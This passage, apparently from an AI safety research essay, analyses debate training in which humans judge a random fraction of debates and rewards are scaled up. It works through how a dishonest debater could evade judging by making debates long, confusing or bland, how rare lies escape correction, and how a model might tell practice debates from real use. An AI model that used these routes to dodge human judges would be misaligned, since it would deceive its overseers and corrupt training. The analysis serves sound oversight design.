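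There are also arguments for predictable checks. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, imagines G police officers on Z miles of road, each watching one mile. Drivers gain V per mile by speeding and pay a fine K if caught. If the officers' positions are secret, the expected fine is KG/Z per mile, and drivers obey everywhere if this exceeds V and speed everywhere otherwise. If the police announce their positions, drivers obey on the G patrolled miles as long as K exceeds V. Announcing is therefore better when KG/Z < V < K, because secret patrols would deter no speeding at all.

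Debates with unscaled rewards can fall in this range. A dishonest debater loses 0.6 if a human judges the debate, which happens with probability 0.02, so the expected loss is 0.012. The bonus for dishonesty is 0.05, which is more than the expected loss but less than 0.6. Announcing which debates will be judged would therefore secure honesty in 2,000 out of 100,000 debates, while secrecy would secure it in none. But dividing the verdict by p is like multiplying the fine by Z/G. The expected fine becomes K however few officers there are, and secrecy then secures honesty in every debate.

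*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) makes a similar case for concentrating checks on an arbitrary group. Of 100 citizens, half would never commit a crime and half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. If they check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each group, and announce this in advance, only 25 do. This works because people can't change their eye colour, whereas a debater may be able to change a debate's length or style. The result also depends on a fixed penalty. In the paper's model, a person offends if the benefit exceeds pT, where p is the chance of a check and T is the penalty. If the penalty were T/p instead, the threshold would be T for every group with any chance of a check, and concentrating the checks would achieve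 nothing.

Large penalties make evasion more tempting. Dividing verdicts by 0.02 multiplies both the value of honesty and the value of escaping a human judge by fifty. If a debater with an average verdict of −0.2 could lower its chance of being judged from 2% to 1%, it would raise its expected score by 0.002 without scaling and by 0.1 with it. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, study a related problem in which firms can invest in avoiding detection. They find that the largest possible fine is best when inspections are a surprise but may be too large when they are announced.

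Cheats also look for the safest place to cheat. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who may lie about their circumstances to get a benefit, when the chance of an audit depends on what they claim. Everyone who lies picks the claim with the highest payment minus expected penalty. The paper's near-optimal audit policies make the tempting false claims almost equally profitable, so that none is a safe choice. Weighting debate verdicts by their true judging rates has a similar effect, because it makes the stakes equal across debates.

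### Verdicts that go missing after selection

Even a random draw can lead to uneven judging rates if some judges don't finish. Suppose judges abandon half of the long debates they receive, and the developer gives both debaters zero reward for those debates. Long debates are then judged at a rate of 1% instead of 2%, but the weight is still 50, so expected rewards are halved. A dishonest debater with an expected reward of −0.2 can reduce its loss to −0.1 by writing at length.

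An honest debater that expects to lose has the same incentive, so length alone doesn't necessarily favour lies. The danger is greater if judges give up on confusing debates and dishonest arguments are easier to make confusing. Lying can then become the better choice, as with the bland, dishonest arguments that humans rarely judged. For example, suppose judges finish 90% of the clear, honest debates and half of the confusing, dishonest ones. An average verdict of −0.1 for honest debates becomes an expected reward of −0.09, while an average verdict of −0.16 for dishonest debates becomes −0.08.

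The developer could pass an abandoned debate to other judges until one finishes it, without having to estimate how often judges give up. If half of judges give up on long debates, each long debate selected for judging will take two judges on average. If nine in ten give up, it will take ten. Every available judge might give up on some debates, and those debates would again have zero probability of being judged.

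Measuring completion rates takes less effort. If judges finish half of the long debates, the developer can divide those verdicts by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. But the rate must be accurate for every kind of transcript debaters can produce. If judges finish 50% of long debates overall but only 20% of those full of cross-references, a debater that uses cross-references faces only 0.2/0.5 = 40% of the intended stakes. A losing debater would have a reason to learn that style, and the measurements would always be somewhat out of date.

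Both remedies also assume that judges who give up would have reached the same verdicts, on average, as those who finish. Suppose 100 judges receive the same dishonest argument. It would fool 40 of them, and the other 60 would see through it if they checked every step, but half of those 60 find the checking too tedious and give up. That leaves 40 verdicts in favour and 30 against, an average of about +0.14, instead of the −0.2 that would have resulted if everyone had finished. Dividing by the 70% completion rate still gives +0.14. Finding replacements from the same pool does too, because the replacements who do the checking give up just as often.

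A length limit can stop debaters from making debates too long for judges to finish, provided it is short enough that nearly every judge does finish. However, it also restricts honest arguments, some of which need the space. It changes the debate game too, so honesty would have to be the best strategy under the shorter limit even if humans judged every debate. And a debater can still be confusing in few words. The developer could also pay some of the judges who gave up to finish, then compare their verdicts with those of the judges who finished the first time. A clear difference would mean that neither replacements nor measured completion rates had restored the intended rewards.

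## Do attitudes to risk change the best strategy?

If a debater cares only about winning or losing, its attitude to risk cannot change its best strategy, so its objective does not have to be linear in reward. Attitudes to risk can matter if arguing well takes effort, if the debater can concede, or if judges give graded scores.

### Which debaters have an attitude to risk?

A person who debates for money has an attitude to risk. Irving and colleagues expected to learn a great deal about debate from debates between people, and developers may want to pay the debaters according to the verdicts. If full judging pays $1 for a win and takes $1 for a loss, judging a random 2% of debates means paying or taking $50 per judged debate to keep the average payment the same. Many people would prefer a certain 40 cents to a 1.4% chance of gaining $50 and a 0.6% chance of losing $50, although both are worth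 40 cents on average.

Policy-gradient training does not by itself give a model a preference about risk, because a reward of 50 in one debate out of fifty has the same average effect as a reward of 1 in every debate. This changes if the training software alters large rewards. For example, clipping rewards to between −10 and 10 has the same effect as the capped utility discussed below.

A model could still have an attitude to risk if it knew how its reward was calculated and had come to care about that reward. That attitude would come from the rest of its training, so the developer could not work it out from the reward formula.

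### When risk makes no difference

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function u, which gives the value a person places on each possible reward. The person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. A person is risk-averse if each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before, and so prefers a guaranteed reward to a gamble with the same average. A person is risk-seeking if each extra unit adds more utility than the one before, and risk-neutral if u is a straight line.

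Let q be the chance that a debater would win if a human judged the debate. Under scaled rewards its expected utility is

(1 − p)·u(0) + p·[q·u(1/p) + (1 − q)·u(−1/p)].

Raising q by Δ adds p·Δ·[u(1/p) − u(−1/p)] to the debater's expected utility. This is positive whenever the debater prefers more reward to less, whatever its attitude to risk. In the running example, q is 0.7 for honest argument and 0.4 for dishonest argument, so every such debater prefers honest argument. The same is true of its opponent, so best responses and equilibria are the same as when every debate is judged.

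The formula works because only three rewards are possible and the chance of receiving zero is the same for every strategy. Switching from dishonest to honest argument makes a gain of 50 more likely and a loss of 50 less likely, so any debater that wants more reward will prefer honest argument, regardless of its attitude to risk.

The result does not depend on expected utility theory, which often predicts people's choices badly. *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011) describes a popular alternative called rank-dependent utility, in which people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. The theory constructs these weights so that nobody chooses an option when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of reward and a better chance of reaching some. Honest argument has that advantage over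 dishonest argument here, so it remains the better choice.

### Effort costs

Honest argument may take more work because the debater has to find and check evidence. Suppose this work raises q from 0.5 to 0.7. The debater will do it only if the gain in expected utility outweighs the effort, so the size of the gain now matters as well as its direction. The table gives the gain for three kinds of reward and utility.

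| Reward and utility | Gain under full judging | Gain at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Win +1/p, loss −1/p; utility equals reward but is capped at ±10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Win +1/p, loss 0; utility is the square root of reward | 0.20 | 0.028 |
| Win 0, loss −1/p; exponential risk aversion of 0.1 | 0.21 | 5.9 |

In the capped case, the debater values a reward of 50 no more than one of 10, so the gain from effort is 0.02 × 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 0.08. If the effort is worthwhile only for a gain above 0.1, the debater would make it under full judging but not when humans judge only 2% of debates. Raising p to 0.1 would reduce the rewards to ±10 and restore the full gain of 0.4, but humans would have to judge five times as many debates.

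A paid debater's limited wealth can cap the penalty. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth. Likewise, a debater with $10 cannot pay a $50 penalty, whatever the contract requires.

A cap also undoes the correction for judging probabilities that depend on the transcript. In the earlier example, humans judged 10% of open, honest debates and 1% of bland, dishonest ones, with average verdicts of −0.1 and −0.2. Dividing verdicts by these probabilities turned a judged loss into a loss of 10 or 100. If the debater treats any loss above 10 as a loss of 10, the expected value to the debater is 0.10 × 10 × (−0.1) = −0.1 for honest argument and 0.01 × 10 × (−0.2) = −0.02 for dishonest argument, so bland dishonesty is again the better strategy. The reassuring result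 above therefore also requires the judging probability to be the same for every strategy.

The prize-only scheme might suit a developer who cannot legally or decently fine people for losing. But to a debater with square-root utility, a 2% chance of winning 50 is worth only 0.02 × √50 = 0.14, while a certain prize of 1 is worth 1. The prize would have to be 2,500 to match the certain prize. The expected payment for each win would then be 50 times what it is under full judging, which could easily cost more than the saving in judges' time.

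Penalties work the other way, because scaling them up strengthens the deterrent for a risk-averse debater. Under exponential risk aversion of strength a, utility is u(x) = (1 − e<sup>−ax</sup>)/a, so each further unit of loss lowers utility by more than the last. With a = 0.1, a certain loss of 1 lowers utility by 1.05, while a 2% chance of losing 50 lowers expected utility by 0.02 × (e<sup>5</sup> − 1)/0.1 = 29.5, which makes the scaled penalty about 28 times as strong a deterrent.

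Risk aversion weakens scaled prizes and strengthens scaled penalties. A risk-averse debater values a p chance of winning 1/p less than a certain gain of 1, and dislikes a p chance of losing 1/p more than a certain loss of 1, even though the averages are the same. With rewards of ±50 and a = 0.1, the penalty has the larger effect, and working harder is again worth about 5.9.

### Conceding a debate

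A stronger deterrent to dishonesty can also drive honest debaters away. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, a debater resigns when it does not think another statement would change the judge's mind. Suppose the software records each resignation as a loss of 1 without asking a human. Under full judging, no debater gains by resigning, because −1 is already the worst possible result.

If humans judge 2% of debates and a debater has exponential risk aversion of 0.1, arguing honestly with a 70% chance of winning gives it an expected utility of −8.7, because of the 0.6% chance of losing 50. Resigning gives it −1.05. The debater would accept a certain loss of up to 6.3 to avoid a debate that it would probably win. If it resigned, its opponent's lies would go unrefuted.

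The developer can prevent this by tossing the same coin for resignations as for other debates. A debater that resigns then loses 50 with probability 0.02 and nothing otherwise. This is the same as arguing with no chance of winning, so every debater prefers to argue. The coin does not help if a debater may decline to take part for a reward of zero, because zero divided by 0.02 is still zero. A debater this risk-averse would decline the debate, even though it would accept it under full judging.

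### Losing debaters and graded scores

Some debaters take risks because the rules reward it, not because they enjoy risk. Irving and colleagues compare them with a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. The fight worsens the player's expected final score but improves the chance of winning, which is all that counts. A losing debater may likewise look for a subtle argument that could turn out to be important. That would be useful, but the debater may instead mislead the judge.

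Suppose a judge could rate a debate from −1 to 1, and an honest debater on the weaker side would receive −0.2. A misleading claim would raise this to +0.1 if the opponent missed it, which has a 30% chance of happening, and lower it to −0.8 if the opponent exposed it. If the judge only declares a winner, the debater is certain to lose by being honest but has a 30% chance of winning with the misleading claim. The average reward is then −1 for honesty and −0.4 for the misleading claim, so every debater who wants more reward would make the claim. Judging only a random fraction of debates neither creates nor removes this incentive.

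Irving and colleagues suggest giving the first debater the graded score and the second its negative, though this requires more of the judge. The misleading claim would then receive 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.53 on average, which is worse than −0.2. Training that updates a model by expected reward then gives it no incentive to make the claim, with or without random judging.

With graded scores, unlike win-or-lose verdicts, a debater's attitude to risk can change its best strategy when humans judge only some debates. Suppose a debater can hedge and score 0.2 for certain if judged, or commit to a definite answer and score 1 with probability 65% and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. With exponential risk aversion of 0.1, committing is better when every debate is judged, with an expected utility of 0.25 against 0.20 for hedging. When humans judge 2% of debates and scores are multiplied by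 50 to compensate, the expected utility is 0.13 for hedging and −10.2 for committing. The developer may therefore have to choose between win-or-lose verdicts, which encourage losing debaters to gamble, and graded scores, which encourage risk-averse debaters to be vague.

### Rare, severe fines

The best-known case for rare, large penalties is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of the alternatives. Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders are risk-neutral, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on police and courts. The state could therefore bring the chance of conviction as close to zero as it liked by raising the fine to match. If offenders are risk-averse, the case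 is stronger because the same change also reduces the number of offences.

If offenders are risk-seeking, however, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leads to more offences. Becker thought offenders usually were risk-seeking, because studies of seven serious crimes had mostly found that the chance of conviction affected offending more than the length of the sentence did. He also warned that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when punishments are very severe. A judge who knew that the loser of a debate would pay $50 instead of $1 might hesitate too, so the developer should not tell judges the multiplier.

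Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, shows that the largest possible fine may be a mistake even when offenders are risk-averse. In his example, everyone has a wealth of 12 and can commit an act that does 1 unit of harm. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from it and the tenth would gain 1. If people were risk-neutral, the state would need a 0.83% chance of a fine of 12.01 to deter the nine, which is an expected fine of 0.1. With exponential risk aversion of 0.1, a 0.6% chance of a fine of 9.84 is enough, which is an expected fine of 0.059.

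The tenth person still commits the act and risks the fine, and Kaplow counts that risk as a cost. With the enforcement costs in his example, the best fine is therefore 9.84, although offenders could pay about 11.9. The cost would be more serious in debate, because honest debaters bear the risk too. They lose 30% of judged debates, so under a penalty-only scheme they have a 0.6% chance of paying the penalty of 50 in each debate. Their average loss is 0.3, but with risk aversion of 0.1 they would pay about 6.3 to avoid the risk. A developer would have to raise their wages by roughly that much per debate for them to take the job.

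### Do people respond as Becker predicts?

One objection to Becker is that people may ignore very unlikely punishments. Dhami and al-Nowaihi quote the economist Steven Levitt, who argues that executions in the United States are so rare and so long delayed that they should not deter a rational criminal. Dhami and al-Nowaihi reply that under expected utility a severe enough punishment deters crime however small its probability, provided there is no limit to how bad a punishment can be. They prove the same for rank-dependent utility and for cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly and give small probabilities too much weight. But with a cap of ±10, the expected loss from a 2% chance of punishment is at most 0.2, so, as Levitt argues, it would not deter an offender who stood to gain more than that.

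Prospect theory also makes a different prediction about prizes. In one version that Dhami and al-Nowaihi use as an illustration, people treat a 2% chance almost as if it were 14%. With a commonly used estimate of how the value of extra money falls as the amount grows, a 2% chance of winning 50 is worth about 4.3 times as much as a certain 1. Rare prizes would then appeal to people as lottery tickets do, whereas under square-root utility the same chance was worth only about a seventh as much as a certain 1.

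*Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (Henderson, 2024) provides some evidence on which prediction is closer. People recruited online played a game in which they saw the result of a virtual coin toss and reported it. One side of the coin paid about 50 cents more than the other, so the 815 participants who saw the less profitable side had a reason to lie. They knew the chance of an audit and the consequences of being found lying or honest.

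| Chance of audit | Consequence | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23.8% |
| 1% | $1 reward for honesty | 27.1% |
| 10% | $1 reward for honesty | 34.1% |
| 1% | $10 reward for honesty | 15.7% |
| 1% | $1 punishment for cheating | 15.5% |
| 10% | $1 punishment for cheating | 10.5% |
| 1% | $10 reward or $1 punishment | 6.8% |

The comparison closest to scaled rewards is between a 10% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of $10. Both add 10 cents to the expected value of honesty, yet 34.1% of people cheated with the frequent reward and 15.7% with the rare one. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Square-root utility predicts the opposite, but the result fits the idea that people give small probabilities too much weight.

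But the frequent $1 reward seems to have backfired. More people cheated with it than with no audit, which accounts for much of the gap. The rare $10 reward did not significantly reduce cheating compared with no audit. Henderson concludes that expected value predicted behaviour poorly. He finds that prospect theory does not fully explain the results either, because a 1% chance of a $1 punishment seemed to reduce cheating while a 1% chance of a $1 reward did not. All the punishments were $1, so the experiment did not test Becker's rare, severe fines. Each person also made only one decision, for small stakes. A developer who pays human debaters should therefore test the payment scheme on them before relying on any of these theories.

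### Do many debates average the risk away?

A debater takes part in many debates, so its luck may even out. Over 100,000 debates, an honest debater's total scaled reward has an expected value of 40,000 and a negligible chance of being negative. This might suggest that even a cautious debater should ignore the risk in each debate.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to this kind of reasoning in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He recalls offering colleagues a bet on a coin toss that paid $200 if they won and cost $100 if they lost. One refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets, because the law of averages would then make him almost certain to come out ahead. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility cannot consistently accept the series if they would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth it could produce. After ninety-nine bets, such a person would refuse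 the hundredth whatever had happened, so they prefer a series of ninety-nine to a series of a hundred. By the same argument, they prefer ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to no bets at all.

Exponential utility meets Samuelson's condition, because under it a person's wealth does not affect which bets they accept. The debater that would pay 6.3 to avoid one honest debate would pay about 630,000 to avoid 100,000 of them, even though it would almost certainly gain around 40,000 from them. It gives tiny chances of enormous losses more weight than everything else. Few people are likely to be this cautious, but the example shows that repetition alone does not remove risk aversion.

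Samuelson explains that insurers reduce risk by dividing it among more owners, while insuring more ships only adds risks. His colleague should therefore have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Similarly, a developer could pay the average scaled reward over 100 debates, so that a judged win or loss counts for 0.5 instead of 50. A debater with exponential risk aversion of 0.1 would value this payment at 0.375, close to its average of 0.4. However, averaging also divides the incentive in each debate by 100. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 would then add only 0.004 per debate, far less than an effort cost of 0.1.

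The theorem covers only people who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth in the relevant range, and Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying it more broadly. If people become more willing to take risks as they grow richer, a long series might be worth accepting. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that someone who maximizes expected utility can accept a series of bets they would refuse individually. His conditions include a limit on how much utility a person can lose and no limit on how much they can gain.

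Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that greater tolerance of risk among richer people does not usually justify the colleague's reasoning. Using a common utility function in which risk tolerance rises with wealth, he calculates that a person needs wealth of 401 to accept one coin-toss bet that wins 200 or loses 100, but 1,103 to accept eleven. Some people should therefore accept one bet but refuse eleven, which is the reverse of what the colleague did.

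Real people often side with the colleague. In *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon*, business students valued gambles that they would play once, 5 times or 50 times. They knew that repetition made the total more variable, but their sense of risk depended more on how likely they thought an overall loss was. People who think like this may well agree to a long series of debates with scaled rewards. But they then still have to decide how much effort to put into each debate, when there is a 98% chance that nobody will judge it.

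## How much noise does the scaled reward add, and what does it do to learning?

An algorithm that trains debaters has to use the rewards of single debates because it has no access to expected rewards. At p = 0.02, these rewards are zero about 98% of the time and +50 or −50 otherwise. They have the right average, but they are so noisy that estimating it takes many debates.

### The variance of a scaled reward

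The variance of a quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The verdict r and the scaled reward I·r/p have the same mean, μ. The variance of the scaled reward then follows in three steps.

1. The coin I is either 0 or 1, so I² = I, and the square of the scaled reward is I·r²/p².
2. The coin is 1 with probability p and is independent of the verdict, so this square has an average of p·E[r²]/p² = E[r²]/p.
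3. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of E[r²]/p − μ².

With verdicts of +1 and −1, r² is always 1, so the variance is 1/p − μ². For honest argument in the running example, this is 50 − 0.16 = 49.84, about 59 times the 0.84 under full judging. For dishonest argument, the variance rises from 0.96 to 49.96. The standard deviation rises from about 0.9 to about 7, while the gap between the two strategies' expected rewards stays at 0.6.

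Nearly all of the scaled reward's variance of 49.84 comes from randomly choosing which debates humans judge. This adds (1/p − 1)·E[r²] = 49 to the variance of 0.84 under full judging. More consistent judges would therefore hardly reduce the total. Even if honest argument won every time, so that full judging had no noise, the scaled reward would still have a variance of 49.

Uneven judging probabilities add more noise. In the earlier example, the judging rates were 3.9% and 0.1%. If each verdict is weighted by 1/p, where p is its true judging rate, the average of 1/p over the two halves is about 513. The variance is about ten times what it would be if every debate had a 2% chance of being judged, for the same number of verdicts.

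### What precision costs in human time

Suppose a developer wants to measure the gap between honest and dishonest argument with a standard error of 0.1, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.1. With n debates per strategy, the squared standard error is the sum of the two strategies' variances divided by n. If humans judge every debate, this is 1.8/n, so the developer needs 180 debates per strategy. With scaled rewards it is 99.8/n, so the developer needs 9,980 per strategy, of which humans judge about 200.

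| Method | Debates per strategy | Verdicts per strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every debate | 180 | 180 |
| Judge 2% and average the scaled rewards of all debates | 9,980 | about 200 |
| Judge 2% and average the verdicts of judged debates only | about 9,000 | about 180 |

Sampling cuts the number of verdicts per debate by a factor of 50. But reaching a given precision then takes slightly more than 50 times as many debates, so sampling saves no human judgments.

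The extra 20 verdicts in the middle row come from luck in the number of debates selected. If 230 debates are selected instead of 200, an honest debater's total scaled reward goes up even though it argued no better. Discarding the unjudged debates and averaging the remaining verdicts removes this effect. The judged debates are a random sample of all the debates, so 180 of them are as informative as 180 debates that the developer deliberately ran and judged. Keeping the zeros requires few extra verdicts here because neither strategy wins nearly all the time. For a debater that wins 95% of its debates, scaled rewards would need about five times as many verdicts as full judging to measure its average reward equally well. Subtracting a baseline from the verdict can remove most of the need for extra verdicts.

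In training, too, a run of 100,000 debates with 2,000 verdicts gives the debaters about as much information on how to win as a run of 2,000 debates where humans judge all of them. Under plain sampling, the other 98,000 debates have a reward of zero, so the debaters learn nothing from them about persuading a judge. If a verdict costs $15 and running a debate costs $0.50, the total cost per verdict is $15.50 when humans judge every debate and $15 + 50 × $0.50 = $40 at p = 0.02. A developer who only wants to train debaters would do better to run 2,000 debates and judge them all.

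Plain sampling makes sense mainly when the debates will take place anyway. For example, a company might have its system defend every answer in a debate while people are using it. The company could instead judge 2,000 separate practice debates, but the system might distinguish them from its real work, which would then have a judging probability of zero. Judging a random 2% of the real debates takes the same amount of human time and gives them all the same incentive. A developer who has a model of the judge can also make use of the unjudged debates.

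### Batches without a verdict

Training software usually updates a model after each batch of debates, using the average over the batch. If humans judge each debate with probability 0.02, a batch of 64 contains no verdict with probability 0.98<sup>64</sup>, or 27%. Another 36% of batches contain exactly one. In a run of 100,000 debates, about 430 of the 1,560 updates would include no human verdict, and in about 560 more, a single debate would determine the direction in which human verdicts push the update. If the debater was honest in that debate, there is a 30% chance that they lost, and the update would then make honest argument less likely. If humans judged every debate, an honest debater would almost never lose most of a batch of 64.

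Larger batches reduce the noise. With 256 debates per batch, only 0.6% of batches contain no verdicts. A batch of 3,200 contains 64 verdicts on average, and its update is about as noisy as one from 64 fully judged debates, but the run then has only 31 updates instead of 1,560. The developer could instead keep the small batches and take smaller steps, which averages the noise over many updates. Either way, learning takes roughly 50 times as many debates as it would if humans judged every one, but hardly any more verdicts.

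A batch with no judged debates can still do harm, because a length penalty applies to every debate and is then the only thing that changes the model. Over a long run, the verdicts' larger weight makes up for this, provided that the training software preserves it. Many programs clip large rewards or rescale each batch, which can change the balance between the verdicts and the penalty.

A debater can still learn a large difference between two common strategies. If it argued honestly in 50,000 debates and dishonestly in the other 50,000, the measured gap would have a standard error of 0.045. The true gap of 0.6 is about thirteen times as large. The noise is a problem when the difference is small or the behaviour is rare.

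### Rare lies

Suppose a debater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a particular lie, such as inventing a citation, in each debate. In 100,000 debates it tells the lie about 100 times, and humans judge about two of those debates. The chance that they judge none is e<sup>−2</sup>, or 13.5%, so the debater could finish training without a human ever judging a debate that contains the lie.

A lie that reaches a judge may still win. If it wins 40% of judged debates, like other dishonest arguments in the running example, there is about a 25% chance that its wins outnumber its losses over the whole run. Its total reward would then be positive, and training could make it more common. There is a 30% chance that wins and losses are equal, including the case with no verdicts, and a 45% chance that the total is negative. Under full judging, humans would read about 100 examples of the lie, and the chance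 of a positive total would be around 2%.

The expected reward for the lie is the same in both cases. But that expectation is an average over many possible training runs, and the developer will usually have only one, in which the actual reward may differ from the average.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because a neural network does not learn about each lie separately. If judges often catch invented statistics, a debater may become less inclined to invent citations too. The size of this effect depends on which lies the network treats as similar. A lucky win for one false claim can also encourage others like it. A lie used once per 1,000 debates is most dangerous when it has little in common with the lies that humans see.

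### Forgetting how to refute lies

Rare correction could also lengthen a self-play cycle that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which honest debaters forget how to refute lies and a liar then wins for a while. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at optimal play.

The length of the lying phase depends on how fast the other debater relearns its defence. Suppose, for illustration, that the liar lies in every debate and its opponent needs 100 verdicts to relearn the defence. This takes 100 debates under full judging and about 5,000 at p = 0.02, so the liar tells about 4,900 more lies before its opponent recovers.

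Forgetting may or may not slow down by the same factor. If only verdicts change the debaters, it does, so the whole cycle lengthens and the share of time spent lying stays about the same. But training may also include updates that apply to every debate, such as a length penalty. This could weaken the habit of checking an opponent's sources, since checking takes words and gains nothing against an honest opponent. The habit would keep weakening at full speed while the verdicts that restore it arrived a fiftieth as often, so the debaters would spend a larger share of their time lying.

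Noise can also start a cycle. Irving and colleagues warn of "dishonest fluctuations", small random shifts towards lying that an unpractised opponent cannot punish. A single judged win with a reward of +50 produces a larger shift than one with a reward of +1, unless the developer reduces the step size.

A partial remedy is to keep a pool of opponents from earlier in training. Some of these still lie, so the current debater has to keep practicing against lies. Irving and colleagues note that the first version of AlphaGo used such a pool and later versions did not need one, and they do not expect it to work in every case. The pool also needs a share of the human verdicts. If 10% of 100,000 debates are against old opponents that lie, humans will judge about 200 of them, and those verdicts have to cover every kind of lie in the pool.

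### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

AI safety researchers considered rare rewards before they proposed debate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, draws heavily on an informal essay of his to describe *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. An agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at a task), but its performance counts in all of them. In one version, the visible rewards are a random subset, as they are for a debater whose debates are each judged with probability 0.02. In another, called active learning, the agent can ask for the rewards it would learn most from.

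The simplest method is to ignore the episodes without a reward and train on the rest. *Concrete Problems* treats this as the baseline to beat and expects it to "result in very slow learning". Plain scaled rewards are essentially this baseline, because a reward of zero has the same effect as leaving the debate out. The goal is to use the episodes without a reward well enough that the agent learns almost as quickly as if it saw every reward. A first experiment might train an agent to balance a pole on a cart, show it the reward in a random 10% of episodes, and compare its progress with that of an agent that saw every reward.

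*Concrete Problems* lists several ways to use the unlabelled episodes. An agent could use them to learn how its environment responds to its actions, which needs no rewards. This is valuable to a robot, but a debater's environment consists of its opponent and the judge, and a debater can learn only how opponents reply from unjudged debates, not what convinces a human. Another suggestion, more relevant to debate, is to predict the reward from signals that are easier to obtain. A cleaning robot might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that looking for visible dirt does too. In debate, the corresponding predictor is a learned judge.

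Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, presented what they believed was the first practical algorithm for the problem. They assumed that rewards were available in a limited set of situations, such as a laboratory, and absent elsewhere. The algorithm first trains an agent where rewards are available. It then treats the agent's own attempts as demonstrations of good behaviour, uses them to infer the reward in the other situations, and continues training there. In simulated control tasks, the resulting agents handled a wider range of situations than agents trained only where rewards were available. The algorithm also did better than fitting a reward model directly to the known rewards. For a debater, the situations without rewards are those that humans never judge. Scaling the reward has no effect there, so the agent's good behaviour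 depends entirely on the inferred reward.

The clearest measurements for language models come from mathematics, where a program can compare a model's answer with a known correct one. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different numbers of questions with known answers and averaged its scores on six sets of maths problems.

| Training questions | Average score |
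|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.0 |
| 1,000 with answers | 39.4 |
| 1,000 with answers, 3,000 without, simply combined | 39.2 to 40.0 |
| 1,000 with answers, 3,000 without, selected by TraPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 with answers | 43.1 |
| 4,000 with answers, 12,000 without, selected by TraPO | 45.6 |
| 45,000 with answers | 45.5 |

With 2.2% of the answers, the model made 77% of the improvement it made with all of them. This result is less encouraging for p = 0.02 than it looks, because the program can use one known answer to score any number of attempts at a question, while each debate needs its own human verdict, even when the question is the same. Also, no opponent is trying to make a wrong answer to a maths problem look right.

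Questions without known answers added very little when Yang and colleagues rewarded the model for confidence or for agreeing with its own most common answer. Their method does better by choosing the questions on which the model's progress over time resembles its progress on questions with known answers. With 4,000 known answers, it matched the average score of full supervision, although the fully supervised model did better on two of the tests. Training without any known answers scored at most 38.3 with 45,000 questions, and a different model trained that way collapsed within tens of training steps. A few known answers were therefore essential, and the other questions helped only with a good way to decide which of the model's own judgments to trust.

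More recent work also tries to choose carefully which questions to label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) labels the questions where a correct answer would be most valuable and uses the model's own answers for others. *DE-Venus* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that unlabelled questions don't directly provide a reward that a program can check.

Theorists study a simpler form of the problem, in which a forecaster follows the advice of several experts and gets a limited number of labels, each showing whether the experts were right in one round. The forecaster's regret is how much worse it does than the best expert. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) proves upper and lower limits on regret that depend on the number of labels in the same way, so in the worst case no method can avoid the added regret from having few labels. Outside the worst case, choosing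 which rounds to label can help a lot. In a simulation with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that a forecaster that chose which rounds to label had only slightly more regret than one that labeled every round, and it used far fewer labels. A developer could apply this to debate by judging the most informative debates more often and weighting each verdict according to how likely its debate was to be judged.

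### What a safety case needs from training

A developer who wants to claim that a trained debater is safe needs to know where training actually ended up. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out four claims that such a developer would have to defend:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could improve its expected reward by much with any other policy.
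- In every such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- That fraction stays small while people use the system.
- The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few mistakes.

If the second claim holds under full judging, it also holds with scaled rewards, because the expected payoffs are the same. But the first claim is about the result of a particular training run, and the proof does not establish whether noisy updates will reach an equilibrium within the budget. Even without sampling, the sketch raises doubts about whether the usual training methods can find an equilibrium in a realistic time. It also lists other ways training could fall short, such as stopping at a point where no small change helps, though a larger one might, or a model avoiding certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them.

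Noise also makes the first claim harder to check. In the sketch, diminishing returns from training would count as evidence that the debaters have converged. But with scaled rewards, progress can appear to stop because the remaining improvements are smaller than the noise.

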